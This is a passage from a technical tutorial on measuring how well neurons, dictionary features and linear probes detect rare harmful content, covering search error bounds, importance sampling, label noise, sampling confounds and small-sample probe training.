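The error-margin paper also measured how often neurons fire on the wrong images at higher thresholds. For the central reservation neuron, the rate falls from 85% to 20% when the threshold is 40% of the neuron's maximum activation, and to 3% when it is 60%. Requiring several neurons to fire together also reduces these errors. One skyscraper neuron fires on 99% of skyscrapers and 55% of other images, while a group of four fires together on 81% of skyscrapers and 13% of other images.

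Dalal and colleagues then checked these rates on 1,050 images from the network's original dataset, after paying people to add missing labels. At the 40% threshold, the rate for central reservations was 15%, lower than on Google's images. But at the 20% threshold, the rate for crosswalks rose from 7% to 16%, and the rate for buffets from 12% to 26%. Sampling error on a few thousand images can't explain such large changes, so they probably come from the difference in the kind of image. A confidence interval calculated on Google's images would not have accounted for that difference.

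They also selected results and then tested them on the same data. They ran 132 comparisons between the two sets of images and kept the 72 that showed a significantly lower rate on the original dataset. A pooled test on those 72 found a lower rate overall, with a p-value below 0.000001. This is unsurprising, because they had picked the comparisons that already showed a lower rate.

### The same method on a text classifier

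Das, Dalal and Hitzler (2025), in *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*, applied the procedure to a small network that sorts news articles into world, sports, business and technology. Its last hidden layer also had 64 neurons. They took labels from words typical of the articles with the highest activations, such as "software, code, internet", and could test 53 neurons. For each neuron, GPT-4 wrote 20 sentences that contained the label's concepts and 20 that didn't. They used half of each set in the confirmation step and the other half in a second test.

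In the first test, 31 neurons fired on at least eight of the ten matching sentences. Only 25 of them did so again in the second test, and 23 of those had a p-value below 0.05. But in the image study, all 20 confirmed neurons stayed above 80% on the new images, probably because the confirmation step there used more than 80 images per label instead of ten sentences.

With only ten sentences, a neuron with a true recall of 60% has a 17% chance of reaching eight, and a neuron with a true recall of 80% has a 32% chance of scoring below eight. Some of the six neurons that dropped out may therefore be as good as some that stayed. Requiring a neuron to pass twice helps screen out weak neurons, since one with a recall of 60% has only about a 3% chance of passing both times.

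The p-values are less reliable than these counts. For 20 of the 25 neurons, Das and colleagues report the p-value for a perfect ranking of ten sentences above ten others. But most of these neurons missed at least one matching sentence and fired on at least one non-matching sentence, which can't happen with a perfect ranking. The 25 neurons also represent fewer than 25 separate discoveries. Seven of them share the label "Iraq, Gaza Strip, Baghdad" or a reordering of it, and all seven probably respond to the world news category that the network had learned to recognise.

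### Guarantees for matching neurons to concepts

Yan and colleagues derived limits on how far a score can be off after a search. They compare naming a neuron with ordinary machine learning in reverse. Training searches many possible networks for one that fits a given concept, while naming a neuron searches many concepts for one that fits a given neuron. Learning theory already has tools for bounding the error of a search, and they adapted these. For recall, the result is that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every one of $m$ candidates satisfies

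$$|\text{measured recall}-\text{true recall}| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2n_+}}$$

If every candidate's measured score is within a given margin of its true score, the candidate with the best measured score has a true score within twice that margin of the best. Yan and colleagues prove this for one neuron and many concepts. Their proof adds up the chances of a large error over all the candidates, so it applies equally to many units and one class.

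With ten positives and a single candidate, the margin is 0.43 at 95% confidence, which is too wide to be useful. A margin of 0.1 requires about 185 positives for one candidate, 530 for 1,000 and 645 for 10,000, so searching 10,000 units requires only about three and a half times as many positives as testing one. The bound has to hold in the worst case, so actual errors are usually smaller.

The corresponding bound for the AUC depends on $n_+n_-/(n_++n_-)$, which never exceeds the number of positives. This bound makes no assumption about how the activations are distributed, so the limit imposed by having few positives does not come from the Hanley–McNeil formula.

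In the earlier simulation of a rare class, the neuron fired 50 times as often as the class occurred. Estimates of recall and AUC, which depend on the number of positives, therefore needed many more examples to stabilize than those of precision and IoU. For a more common class, AUC stabilized faster than precision, recall and IoU. Accuracy stabilized fastest in both cases, but it is of little use for a rare class.

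Yan and colleagues also used resampling to give each neuron a set of plausible labels instead of one. They repeated the search on 100 resamples and added labels to the set, most frequent first, until it covered at least 95 of the 100 results. On the image classifier ResNet-50, the most frequent label came up in 79% of the resamples on average with Network Dissection and 67% with CLIP-Dissect. On a newer network, ConvNeXt-Base, it came up in only 28% with Network Dissection, and it took about seven labels to cover 90% of the results. A published label for a neuron in that network could easily have been different with another set of images.

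Resampling takes little computation because the network has to process each image only once. For CLIP-Dissect, 100 resamples added about 30% to the running time. A formula gives the chance that the set contains the right label, but it assumes that the right label is among the candidates and beats the others by a clear margin. The proof also treats the 100 searches as independent, although they reuse the same images, so any peculiarities in those images affect all of them. With small samples, the formula probably overstates the chance.

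### How much a fitted direction varies

A direction computed from labelled examples has another source of error, because a different sample gives a different direction. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) measured this variation by keeping the positive examples fixed and training 50 vectors, each with a new set of $N$ random examples. The variance of the vectors, summed over all neurons, fell roughly as $1/N$ for networks that process images, text, tables, or images and text together. It followed this pattern most closely when the vector was the difference between the averages of the two sets, which also took much less computation than training a classifier.

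However, the variance in this experiment comes only from the random examples. As $N$ grows, the vectors converge to the direction that fits these particular positives, which may differ from the direction for the whole class. In a further experiment, Wenkmann and Garreau found that increasing the number of positives also made the vectors more stable.

A simple model shows how much each kind of example matters. Suppose a layer has 1,000 independent neurons whose activations have a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The total variance of the difference between the averages is then

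$$1000\left(\frac{1}{n_+}+\frac{1}{n_-}\right)$$

If the distance between the true averages is 5, a direction estimated from ten positive and ten negative examples has a cosine similarity of about 0.33 with the true direction. This rises to 0.45 with ten positives and 1,000 negatives, and to 0.83 with 100 positives and 1,000 negatives. These numbers only illustrate the pattern, because in real networks neurons are correlated and the noise is concentrated in fewer directions.

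The TCAV score can vary between runs even when the direction is stable. Researchers often use this score to summarise a concept's influence. It is the share of a category's inputs for which a small step along the direction raises the network's output for that category. For the concept "striped" and the category "zebra", it is the share of zebra pictures for which the step raises the zebra output. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the score often stopped falling as they added random examples. They attribute this to inputs on which the step has almost no effect. For these inputs, a tiny change in the direction can turn a small increase into a small decrease, and the score depends only on whether the output rises. One run might give 0.7 and another 0.5, and a score of 0.5 would mean that the concept has no consistent effect. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random examples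 among several runs and averaging the scores.

In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) dispute this advice. Dividing the examples makes each vector noisier, so they train one vector on all the examples and change the score. Each input contributes a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the size of the effect, and the number is about 0.5 when the step has almost no effect. If the activations follow a normal distribution, a suitable version of this score has the same average as the score from dividing the examples, and no larger variance.

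A team with few positives has the most reason not to divide its data when dividing would split the positives too, because ten positives divided over five runs leave two for each. Wenkmann and Garreau divide only the random examples and reuse all the positives in every run. This can make their averages look very stable, but if the ten positives are unrepresentative, every run has the same error and averaging doesn't remove it.

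## Choosing which examples to label, and the bias the choice brings

The error estimates for small samples rely on random sampling, but teams usually search for positive examples instead, which distorts the scores. If a team records how it searched, it can correct some of this distortion with a formula. The remaining distortion depends on which examples the team collects.

### Random samples of a rare class

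If 0.1% of messages are harmful, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance ($0.999^{300}$) of containing no positives. A team would have to label about 3,000 random messages for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Random samples are still the best source of negatives, because the team can use them to measure how often a unit fires on ordinary traffic.

### Labelling only the strongest activations

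The usual shortcut is to run many unlabelled inputs through the network and look only at those that activate a unit most. Oikarinen and Weng noted that one popular method for describing neurons used only the top 15 of 50,000 images, and another used the top 100. When they ablated the neurons of ResNet-50, the top 15 images accounted for 0.26% of a neuron's total effect on average, the top 100 for 1.5%, and the top 5,000 for 31%. The effect was more concentrated in later layers, and may be even more so in recent language models.

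When a unit is used as a detector, labels on its top inputs measure its precision at a very high threshold but not its recall. All of its top 50 messages can be threats even if it fires on only one threat in ten.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), which studies how AI agents use tools, still names dictionary features from their top-activating examples, though it treats the names as reading aids rather than as definitive. One experiment in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) bases each feature description on ten passages drawn from the 100 that activate the feature most. The paper also notes that the choice of text collection determines which features it can score at all. A safety team would have the same problem searching news articles for a feature that responds to drug dealers' slang, because the feature may never fire there.

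*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) offers a partial remedy that needs no labels. It has language models write texts similar to those that activate a feature, then measures how often the feature fires on the new texts. A low rate means the feature misses many texts that share what its own examples have in common. But because the new texts imitate the old ones, the test cannot find forms of the class on which the feature never fired.

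### Mixing top and random inputs

Some researchers label a mixture, with half the inputs taken from those with the highest activations and half drawn at random. The scores are still wrong unless the researchers correct for the mixture, even though it seems to cover both high and low activations. In their study of scores, Oikarinen and colleagues took 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 at random. When the labels became too broad, correlation dropped for 99.9% of real units with uniform sampling but for only 60% with the mixture.

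Suppose 400 of 100,000 messages are harmful, and a unit fires on 200 of those and on nothing else. Its true recall is 50%, and its correlation with harmfulness is 0.71. The 25 messages from the top of the list are all harmful, and the unit fires on all of them. The 25 random messages include one of the 200 harmful messages the unit misses only about 5% of the time. In the other 95% of cases, the team measures a recall of 100% and, if it scores only whether the unit fires, a correlation of 1.

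Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why neuron descriptions from a 2023 OpenAI project had very high correlations on such mixed samples, even though other researchers found that their F1 scores were relatively low.

Including weaker activations in the sample helps somewhat. The research group EleutherAI draws activating examples from deciles of a feature's activation distribution and adds twenty random examples on which the feature is inactive. The sample shows what the feature does at moderate activations, but it includes positives that the feature misses only if they happen to be among the twenty random examples.

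To correct the bias, the team can weight each labelled message by the number of messages it represents. In the example, the top 0.2% contains 200 messages and the team labelled 25 of them, so each counts as 8. If the other 25 come from the remaining 99,800 messages, each counts as 3,992. The estimated number of missed positives is then right on average, but it is zero in 95% of samples and about 4,000 in most of the others. Weighting therefore removes the bias but leaves a very large random error. To reduce that error, the team has to sample more often where positives are likely.

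### Importance sampling

Statisticians call this approach importance sampling. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used it to choose which images to label for neurons in image classifiers. They wanted to estimate the correlation between a neuron's activations and the presence of what its description names. Having three paid workers label all 50,000 images would have cost about $600 for each pair of neuron and description.

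**Writing the score as an average.** The correlation is the average over all $N$ inputs of a contribution

$$h_i = z(a_i)\, z(y_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the activation, $y_i$ is the label, and $z$ means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation.

**Finding the ideal sampling weights.** Uniform sampling draws every input with probability $p_i = 1/N$. If the team draws input $i$ with some other probability $q_i$, the estimate varies least when

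$$q_i \propto |h_i|\,p_i$$

so the inputs that contribute most should come up most often. For a class with a prevalence of 0.1%, $z(y_i)$ is about 32 for a positive and −0.03 for a negative. A positive whose activation is five standard deviations above average contributes about 158, while a negative half a standard deviation above average contributes −0.016. Nearly all the labelling effort should therefore go to positives with unusual activations.

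**Replacing the unknown labels.** The ideal weights depend on the labels, which the team does not have yet. Oikarinen and colleagues used guesses $\hat{y}_i$ from SigLIP, a cheap model that estimates how well a caption fits an image:

$$q_i \propto |z(a_i)\,z(\hat{y}_i) + \varepsilon|$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$, set to 0.001, means that inputs can still be sampled when the first term is zero. For text, the stand-in could be an existing filter or a language model prompted with the labelling policy.

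**Reweighting.** People label the $n$ inputs drawn, and each then counts in proportion to $p_i/q_i$:

$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{p_i}{q_i}\,h_i$$

An input that was 20 times as likely to be chosen as it would be under uniform sampling counts one-twentieth as much. The averages and standard deviations inside $h_i$ need the same reweighting first. Reweighting removes the bias exactly for a simple average but leaves a small bias for a correlation, because the averages and standard deviations are themselves estimates. This remaining bias shrinks as the sample grows.

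Importance sampling needed one-thirtieth as many labels as uniform sampling to reach about the same error, both in a simulation with known labels and in a trial with paid workers. The trial covered only five neurons, chosen for clear concepts such as "lizard", so the gain will probably be smaller for a class whose members are harder to recognise.

If no cheap model is available, the activations alone can guide the draw, with $q_i \propto z(a_i)^2+\varepsilon$. Oikarinen and colleagues found this worse than using SigLIP but much better than uniform sampling. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), the revised version of their study, replaces $\varepsilon$ with a fixed share of uniform sampling:

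$$q_i = 0.8\,q_i^{\text{act}} + 0.2\,p_i$$

where $q_i^{\text{act}}$ is the probability based on activations. Since $q_i$ is now at least a fifth of $p_i$, no labelled input can count more than five times as much as in a uniform sample. This prevents a single unlikely draw from dominating the result.

A sample drawn this way suits one unit. A team that compares 10,000 units cannot label a new sample for each, so it would have to choose one sample using only the cheap model and reuse the labels for every unit.

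### When the cheap model misses part of the class

For example, a team might have 100,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. An old filter flags 1,000 messages, including 80 of the harmful ones. The 20 it misses are all threats in coded language. The team labels 100 flagged messages and 100 unflagged ones.

| Group | Messages | Harmful | Labelled | Weight of each label | Positives expected in the sample |
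|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 80 | 100 | 10 | 8 |
| Not flagged | 99,000 | 20 | 100 | 990 | 0.02 |

The sample contains about eight positives, whereas 200 random labels would contain none 82% of the time. But about 98% of the time, the team finds no coded threats. If a unit fires on every explicit threat and no coded ones, its true recall is 80%, but the team will almost always measure 100%. The reweighting is correct on average only because one sample in 50 contains a coded threat, which then counts as 990 positives.

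Labelling more unflagged messages reduces the uncertainty only slowly. If the team labels 1,000 of them and finds no positives, the 95% upper limit on the rate of positives in that group is 0.3%. At that rate, the group could still contain nearly 300 positives, more than three times as many as the filter found. Adding a second search method, such as user reports or clusters of activations, is often a better use of effort because it is likely to miss different positives than the filter does.

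*Beyond Top Activations* measures how the gain depends on the low-compute model, SigLIP. It groups 2,048 neurons by how well SigLIP detects the described concept, and compares the two ways of drawing 180 images for each neuron. The error is the estimate's average distance from the true correlation, divided by the true correlation.

| SigLIP's AUC for the concept | Neurons | Error, uniform sampling | Error, importance sampling |
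|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 217 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 209 | 41% | 35% |
| 0.8–0.95 | 204 | 45% | 30% |
| 0.95–0.99 | 359 | 51% | 21% |
| Above 0.99 | 1,059 | 68% | 9% |

A poor stand-in thus does no harm on average, but it brings almost no benefit. Even a stand-in with a high AUC can miss part of the class. If a fifth of the threats are coded, and the old filter scores them like ordinary messages while giving explicit threats the highest scores, its AUC is still about 0.9.

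### Wrong labels

All these methods treat the labels as correct. In the trial with paid workers, nine people rated each of 300 images, and Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that 13% of the ratings were wrong. When a class is rare, that error rate produces far more false positives than true ones. If 1,000 inputs contain ten positives, one rating per input gives about nine correct "yes" answers and 129 wrong ones.

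A majority vote among three raters lowers the error rate to 4.6% if their mistakes are independent. That still leaves about 46 harmless inputs labelled positive, alongside nine or ten real positives. A perfect unit would then seem to have a recall of only 17%, because it stays inactive on most of the inputs labelled positive.

Bayes' rule takes the rarity of the class into account. Let $\pi$ be the probability that an input is positive before anyone rates it, and $\eta$ the error rate. After the ratings, the odds that the input is positive are

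$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\right)^{\text{yes}-\text{no}}$$

With $\eta = 0.13$, each "yes" multiplies the odds by 6.7 and each "no" divides them by 6.7. At a prior of 1%, the odds start at 1 to 99. If an input gets three "yes" votes, the odds rise by a factor of about 300 to roughly 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If it gets two "yes" votes and one "no", the "no" cancels one "yes", and the other "yes" raises the probability to only 6%. A majority vote would label both inputs positive.

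| Prior | Two "yes" votes of three | Three "yes" votes of three |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 43% | 97% |
| 1% | 6% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 23% |

The prior has to be the rate of harmful content among the inputs that people rated. If a filter picked those inputs and half are harmful, two votes out of three are good evidence that an input is harmful. Using the lower rate from ordinary traffic would wrongly discard many real positives.

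Oikarinen and colleagues tried two priors. A prior of 1% for every input worked only about as well as a majority vote, partly because correlation doesn't depend on the overall scale of the labels. Using SigLIP's prediction for each image as the prior gave the same accuracy with about one-fifth of the ratings.

The formula assumes that raters make independent mistakes at the same rate. But a sarcastic threat or an unfamiliar slur may mislead all three raters, and then a third vote adds little. *Beyond Top Activations* tested a version that allows some inputs to be harder than others. That version did slightly worse, possibly because nine ratings are too few to estimate how hard an input is.

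Another option is to use better raters. Fleiss's kappa measures agreement between raters, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.395 for the paid workers in the trial and 0.774 when three of the researchers rated images for the same neurons. A team with only a few hundred examples can often have people who know the policy label them carefully.

### How much of the saving comes from the cheap model

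Together, the two methods reduced the estimated cost of evaluating 1,000 pairs of neurons and descriptions from $108,000 to $720. The $720 covers 90 images per pair and two raters per image, at $0.004 a rating. The $108,000 is the estimated cost of reaching the same accuracy with uniform sampling and simpler ways of combining votes. *Beyond Top Activations* uses 180 images per pair and three raters per image, which triples the cost to about $2,160. Its expected error in each correlation is also higher, at about 20%, compared with 12% in the 2025 version.

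*Beyond Top Activations* reports that SigLIP's guesses alone are about as accurate as its guesses combined with 100 human ratings per pair, or 800 ratings alone. The paper therefore advises teams that can't afford more than 100 ratings per pair to rely on SigLIP alone. That advice suits concepts such as lizards in photographs, but a team building a detector because the existing filter is poor has no equally good model to rely on.

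The model can also bias results towards candidates that share its mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues compared several methods for describing neurons, and the best-scoring method uses SigLIP to choose its descriptions. In the 2026 results for one network, its average correlation was 0.10 with the same prior for every image and 0.25 with SigLIP's predictions as the prior. Its lead over the runner-up was statistically significant only with SigLIP's predictions. Oikarinen and Weng had earlier warned against using one model both to produce descriptions and to score them. Similarly, a team that picks units because they match its old filter should not use that filter to settle doubtful labels.

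### The interpretability illusion

Even when the labels and weights are correct, they describe only the collection from which the examples came. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran sentences from several text datasets through BERT and looked at the sentences that activated each neuron most. Within one dataset, these often had an obvious theme, but the same neuron's top sentences in another dataset often had a different theme. A neuron examined with only one dataset could therefore appear to encode one simple concept while encoding something far more complex.

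The illusion also affected directions, so using a probe instead of a single neuron does not avoid it. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace it partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets, which each cover only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. Suppose a unit responds to urgent commands. Its top examples would be calls to violence in a collection of extremist posts, and instructions to take the pan off the heat in a collection of recipes. A team with only the extremist posts would call it an incitement unit because every label would support that name.

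*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that a varied collection of text makes the illusion less likely. It uses The Pile, which combines many smaller datasets, and each of its prompt sets includes examples from at least two of them. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron activates most strongly on only one kind of text. It is easy to check how many sources a unit's top examples come from, and a unit whose top examples all come from one source deserves suspicion.

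### Differences that come with the collection

If a team takes its positive examples from one source and its negative examples from another, it may find a unit that responds to the source rather than the class. None of the tests for chance associations would reveal this, because the association in the sample is real. A confirmation set or a sample ten times as large would have the same flaw if it came from the same two sources.

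Suppose 45 of 50 positives come from a forum and 5 from newspapers, and the 50 negatives have the reverse split. A unit that fires on every forum post and no newspaper text has an AUC of 0.90. Comparing positives only with negatives from the same source lowers the AUC to 0.5, which shows that the unit detects the source and not the harmful content. This comparison would be impossible if all the positives had come from the forum and all the negatives from newspapers.

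Length can cause the same mistake. When a team reduces a message to its highest token activation, longer messages have more chances to reach a high value. If the activations of an irrelevant unit are independent and have the same distribution everywhere, the chance that a message of $n$ tokens has a higher maximum than one of $m$ tokens is

$$\frac{n}{n+m}$$

If each text is scored by a unit's maximum activation over its tokens, an irrelevant unit has an AUC of 0.96 when positives have 500 tokens and negatives have 20. Averaging over tokens avoids this particular effect, but it can dilute the signal from a short threat in a long message. Matching the lengths of positives and negatives is safer.

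Format and topic can also bias the sample. Jailbreak prompts often contain long instructions and role-play, so if the harmless prompts are all plain questions, a unit that responds to role-play will look like a unit for harmful requests. Similarly, if every weapons question in the sample concerns chemistry, a unit that responds to chemistry will score well as a detector of weapons questions. Predicting the labels from length, source, date and topic alone can help reveal these biases. If that predictor reaches an AUC of 0.9, a unit's AUC of 0.92 is very little evidence that the unit responds to harmful content.

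Synthetic text has the style of the model that wrote it. If a language model wrote the positives and people wrote the negatives, they will differ in vocabulary, punctuation and spelling mistakes. Having the same model write both removes much of this difference but does not show whether the unit works on human text. Labels taken from the prompts are also incomplete, as Oikarinen and colleagues note in their study of scores. A message generated as "harassment" may also contain a threat, but it will count as a negative for "threat" unless someone checks it. Missing labels of this kind favour classes that are too narrow.

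### Near-miss negatives

Near-miss negatives show what a unit responds to within a topic. For "incites violence", they include news reports, court records, song lyrics, film reviews, sports talk, jokes, and posts that quote a threat to condemn it. A team can find them by labelling the messages on which a promising unit fires, or by reading messages that cluster with known positives. People or a language model can also write them, as long as somebody checks each one against the policy.

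The next example concerns a unit that responds to violent vocabulary. All the numbers are invented.

| Kind of message | Share of traffic | Unit fires on | Alarms per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incites violence | 0.05% | 90% | 450 |
| Near-misses | 0.5% | 80% | 4,000 |
| Everything else | 99.45% | 0.1% | 995 |

About 8% of the alarms are correct. A team with no near-misses among its negatives would have estimated a false positive rate of 0.1% and a precision of 31%. A team that made half its negatives near-misses but forgot to weight them would have estimated a false positive rate of 40% and a precision of about 0.1%.

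The weighting used for top and random inputs also corrects this bias. The team estimates the false positive rate separately for near-misses and ordinary messages, then weights each rate by that group's share of traffic. The near-miss rate is also useful on its own, because a unit that fires on 90% of positives and 80% of near-misses mostly detects the topic, however the rates are weighted.

If a team collects near-misses because one unit fired on them, using them to compare units biases the comparison against that unit. All of them are that unit's mistakes, so another unit will usually look better on them even if it makes just as many mistakes elsewhere. When comparing units, the team should collect near-misses without using any candidate unit to find them, or include some that each candidate fired on.

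### Matched pairs

A matched pair takes this further by keeping everything the same except the feature that decides the label. "Bring bats tonight and make them bleed" could be paired with "He told them to bring bats tonight and make them bleed, the court heard". The topic and most of the words are the same, but only the first message calls for violence. For each pair $i$, the team computes the difference

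$$d_i = a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}$$

between the activations on the positive and the negative, and then looks at the average difference and the share of pairs in which the positive is higher.

Pairing also reduces random error. If activations have variance $\sigma^2$ and the two activations in a pair have correlation $r$, their difference $d_i$ has variance $2\sigma^2(1-r)$. With $r=0.8$, this is one-fifth of the variance for unrelated examples, so ten pairs estimate the average difference as precisely as 50 positives and 50 unrelated negatives.

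However, counting only which member of each pair scores higher makes chance successes more likely. An irrelevant unit has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ordering all ten pairs correctly, compared with a 1 in 184,756 chance of ranking ten positives above ten negatives. In a search of 10,000 units, about ten would order every pair correctly by chance. The team would need 18 pairs to bring the expected number of chance successes below 0.05, so it makes sense to search with ordinary examples and use matched pairs to test the shortlist.

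The edits can introduce their own pattern. If every negative ends with "the court heard", a unit that responds to legal language will separate the pairs perfectly, but by activating more on the negatives. The team should vary the edits, so that some negatives report a threat, some reject it and some turn it into fiction. It should also include edits that change the wording but not the label. A unit whose activation shifts as much for these edits as for those that change the label is responding to the editing itself.

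### Annotators' views and the wording of the policy

Bayes' rule combines votes as if every message had one correct label that raters sometimes miss. But people may read the same insult as hateful or as friendly teasing depending on their politics, age or membership of the group it mentions. Adding raters from the same background makes the label more consistent without making it more representative. If half of all users would call a message hateful but the raters come mostly from the other half, the combined label will be "not hateful" with high confidence.

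A team can check how much the choice of raters matters by scoring each unit separately against each rater's labels. If a unit has an AUC of 0.9 for one rater and 0.7 for another, the combined score depends on who did the labelling. The team then has to either decide which rater's interpretation fits the policy and instruct the raters accordingly, or leave out the disputed messages and state that the score covers only clear cases.

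The wording of the policy can change the result just as much. In the first section's toy table, "Somebody should burn his house down" is a positive. If the policy defined incitement as a call to injure people and excluded damage to property, the message would become a negative, and the unit's precision would drop from 50% to 25%, its recall from 67% to 50% and its AUC from 0.73 to 0.67. Written instructions should therefore settle such borderline cases before labelling starts, and the team should store the policy version with each label. When the policy changes, the team can then relabel the affected messages and recompute the scores from the stored activations.

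## Combining many units in a detector trained on few examples

A single unit rarely responds to all the examples in a class, so a probe can do better by adding up the activations of many units, each with its own learned weight. But ten positive examples leave nearly all of these weights undetermined, so the probe's quality depends heavily on choices the team makes before training.

### More weights than examples

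Suppose a team has ten positive and ten negative examples, and a layer has 4,000 neurons. A linear probe scores a message by $w\cdot x+b$, so training has to set 4,001 numbers from 20 labels. When a layer has more neurons than there are examples, there are almost always infinitely many choices of weights that give every training example exactly the right score, even if the team shuffles the labels. A perfect result on the training examples is therefore no evidence that the probe has learned the class.

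Regularisation is a way of choosing among probes by adding a penalty for large weights to the training error. A probe that relies on a tiny difference in one neuron needs a large weight on that neuron, which also magnifies random variation in new messages. The penalty favours probes that rely on several neurons with clearer differences.

Some training methods never converge without a penalty on the weights. Once a logistic regression separates the positive and negative examples, doubling $w$ and $b$ always lowers its error, so training would keep increasing the weights forever. For a positive example with a score of 3, doubling them reduces the error from 0.049 to 0.0025.

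### Three ways to set the weights

The simplest probe uses the difference of class means described earlier, with a threshold halfway between the two means:

$$w=\bar x_+-\bar x_-,\qquad b=-\tfrac12\,w\cdot(\bar x_++\bar x_-)$$

The difference of means needs no penalty because it computes only two averages, but it ignores how neurons vary together. Linear discriminant analysis corrects for this with $w=\Sigma^{-1}(\bar x_+-\bar x_-)$, where $\Sigma$ records how strongly each pair of neurons varies together. For 4,000 neurons, $\Sigma$ has about eight million distinct entries. Twenty examples are far too few to estimate them, but a team could estimate them from unlabelled traffic, which is almost entirely harmless.

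Logistic regression instead looks for the weights that minimise

$$\sum_i c_i\log\left(1+e^{-s_i(w\cdot x_i+b)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Here $s_i$ is $+1$ for a positive and $-1$ for a negative, $c_i$ is the importance of example $i$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, called an L2 penalty because it uses squared weights. This probe is more closely related to the first one than it looks. If all examples count equally and $b$ has its best value, the slope of the error at $w=0$ is

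$$-\frac{n_+n_-}{n_++n_-}\,(\bar x_+-\bar x_-)$$

A very large $\lambda$ keeps $w$ close to zero, so $w$ points in almost the same direction as the difference of class means. Lowering $\lambda$ turns $w$ towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the training positives and negatives.

A team with ten positives cannot tell which $\lambda$ is best, because it would have to choose using two or three held-out positives. For this reason, Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed their probes' settings in advance. The team should also divide each neuron's activations by their standard deviation on unlabelled traffic. Otherwise, the penalty has little effect on neurons with large activations, because they need only small weights.

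A third approach first selects the $k$ most promising units and then trains a regression on those alone. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, applied it to dictionary features. If $\bar z_{i,+}$ and $\bar z_{i,-}$ are the average activations of feature $i$ on positives and negatives, the selected set is

$$I=\underset{i}{\text{top-}k}\ \left|\bar z_{i,+}-\bar z_{i,-}\right|$$

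They then trained a logistic regression on these features with an L1 penalty, $\lambda\sum_i|w_i|$, which sets many of the weights to exactly zero.

Selection reduces the number of weights, but it can pick units by luck. With ten positives and a dictionary of 16,384 features, chance matches among rarely firing features could make up half of a selection of 128. Cross-validating the probe also requires repeating the selection within each split. If the features are selected once using all the examples, the held-out examples have already influenced the probe, and the measured accuracy will be too high.

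### From tokens to one score

Combining the activations $x_t$ of a text's $T$ tokens into one score is called pooling.

| Pooling | Calculation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t w\cdot x_t$ | Dilutes a short threat in a long text |
| Maximum | $\sum_i w_i\max_t x_{t,i}$ | Combines values from different tokens |
| Last token | $w\cdot x_T$ | Depends on how the text ends |
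| Attention | $\sum_t a_t\,(v\cdot x_t)$ | Has twice as many weights to learn |

Using only the last token can work because a language model computes each token's activations from that token and all earlier ones. The last token's activations may therefore carry information about the whole message.

Attention pooling learns one list of weights, $q$, for how much each token matters, and another, $v$, for the evidence it provides:

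$$a_t=\frac{e^{q\cdot x_t}}{\sum_{s=1}^{T}e^{q\cdot x_s}}$$

The earlier 40-token message had a value of 8 on one token and 0.2 on each of the others, so mean pooling gave it a score of about 0.4. With attention pooling, if $q\cdot x_t$ is 4 for the important token and 0 for the others, that token gets 58% of the weight and the pooled score is about 4.7.

With ten positive examples, mean or last-token pooling is a safer starting point than attention pooling, which also requires the probe to learn which tokens matter. In Tyagi and Heimersheim's spam experiments, attention probes had lower AUCs than other probes when negatives far outnumbered positives, though they often reached high recall when trained on balanced data.

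### Dictionary features against plain probes

Dictionary features seem well suited to small samples. If one feature already stands for threats, training a probe only requires finding that feature, rather than learning weights for thousands of neurons. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying front-page headlines or whether one sentence follows from another. They used last-token activations from one layer of Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

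Their comparison imitates someone who has several methods available and picks one without access to the test data. They call it the "quiver of arrows". The basic quiver holds five kinds of probe trained directly on the layer's activations:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression after compressing the activations to a few directions
- a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples
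- XGBoost, which combines many decision trees
- a small neural network

For each task, they chose the probe with the highest AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They then added dictionary-feature probes to the candidates and repeated the procedure. If dictionary features help in practice, the second test AUC should be higher on average. Training many dictionary probes and reporting whichever did best on the test data would have favored probes that scored well by chance.

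With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the procedure chose a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues expected this, since plentiful data leaves little for the dictionary to contribute. They then made the tasks harder in four ways:

| Difficulty | What they varied | Result for dictionary features |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples, in 20 steps | No meaningful average gain |
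| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positives, in the training and test data | No meaningful average gain |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | No meaningful average gain |
| Shifted data | Eight tasks with changed language, names or difficulty | Often worse than logistic regression |

They used the quiver only for the first two settings. When labels are wrong or the data has shifted, the validation set no longer resembles the test set, so they compared logistic regression directly with one dictionary probe.

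One of the shifted tasks suggests why dictionary features generalised poorly. A single feature recognised the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. A team that picks a dictionary feature to match ten English threats could end up with a detector for English threats only.

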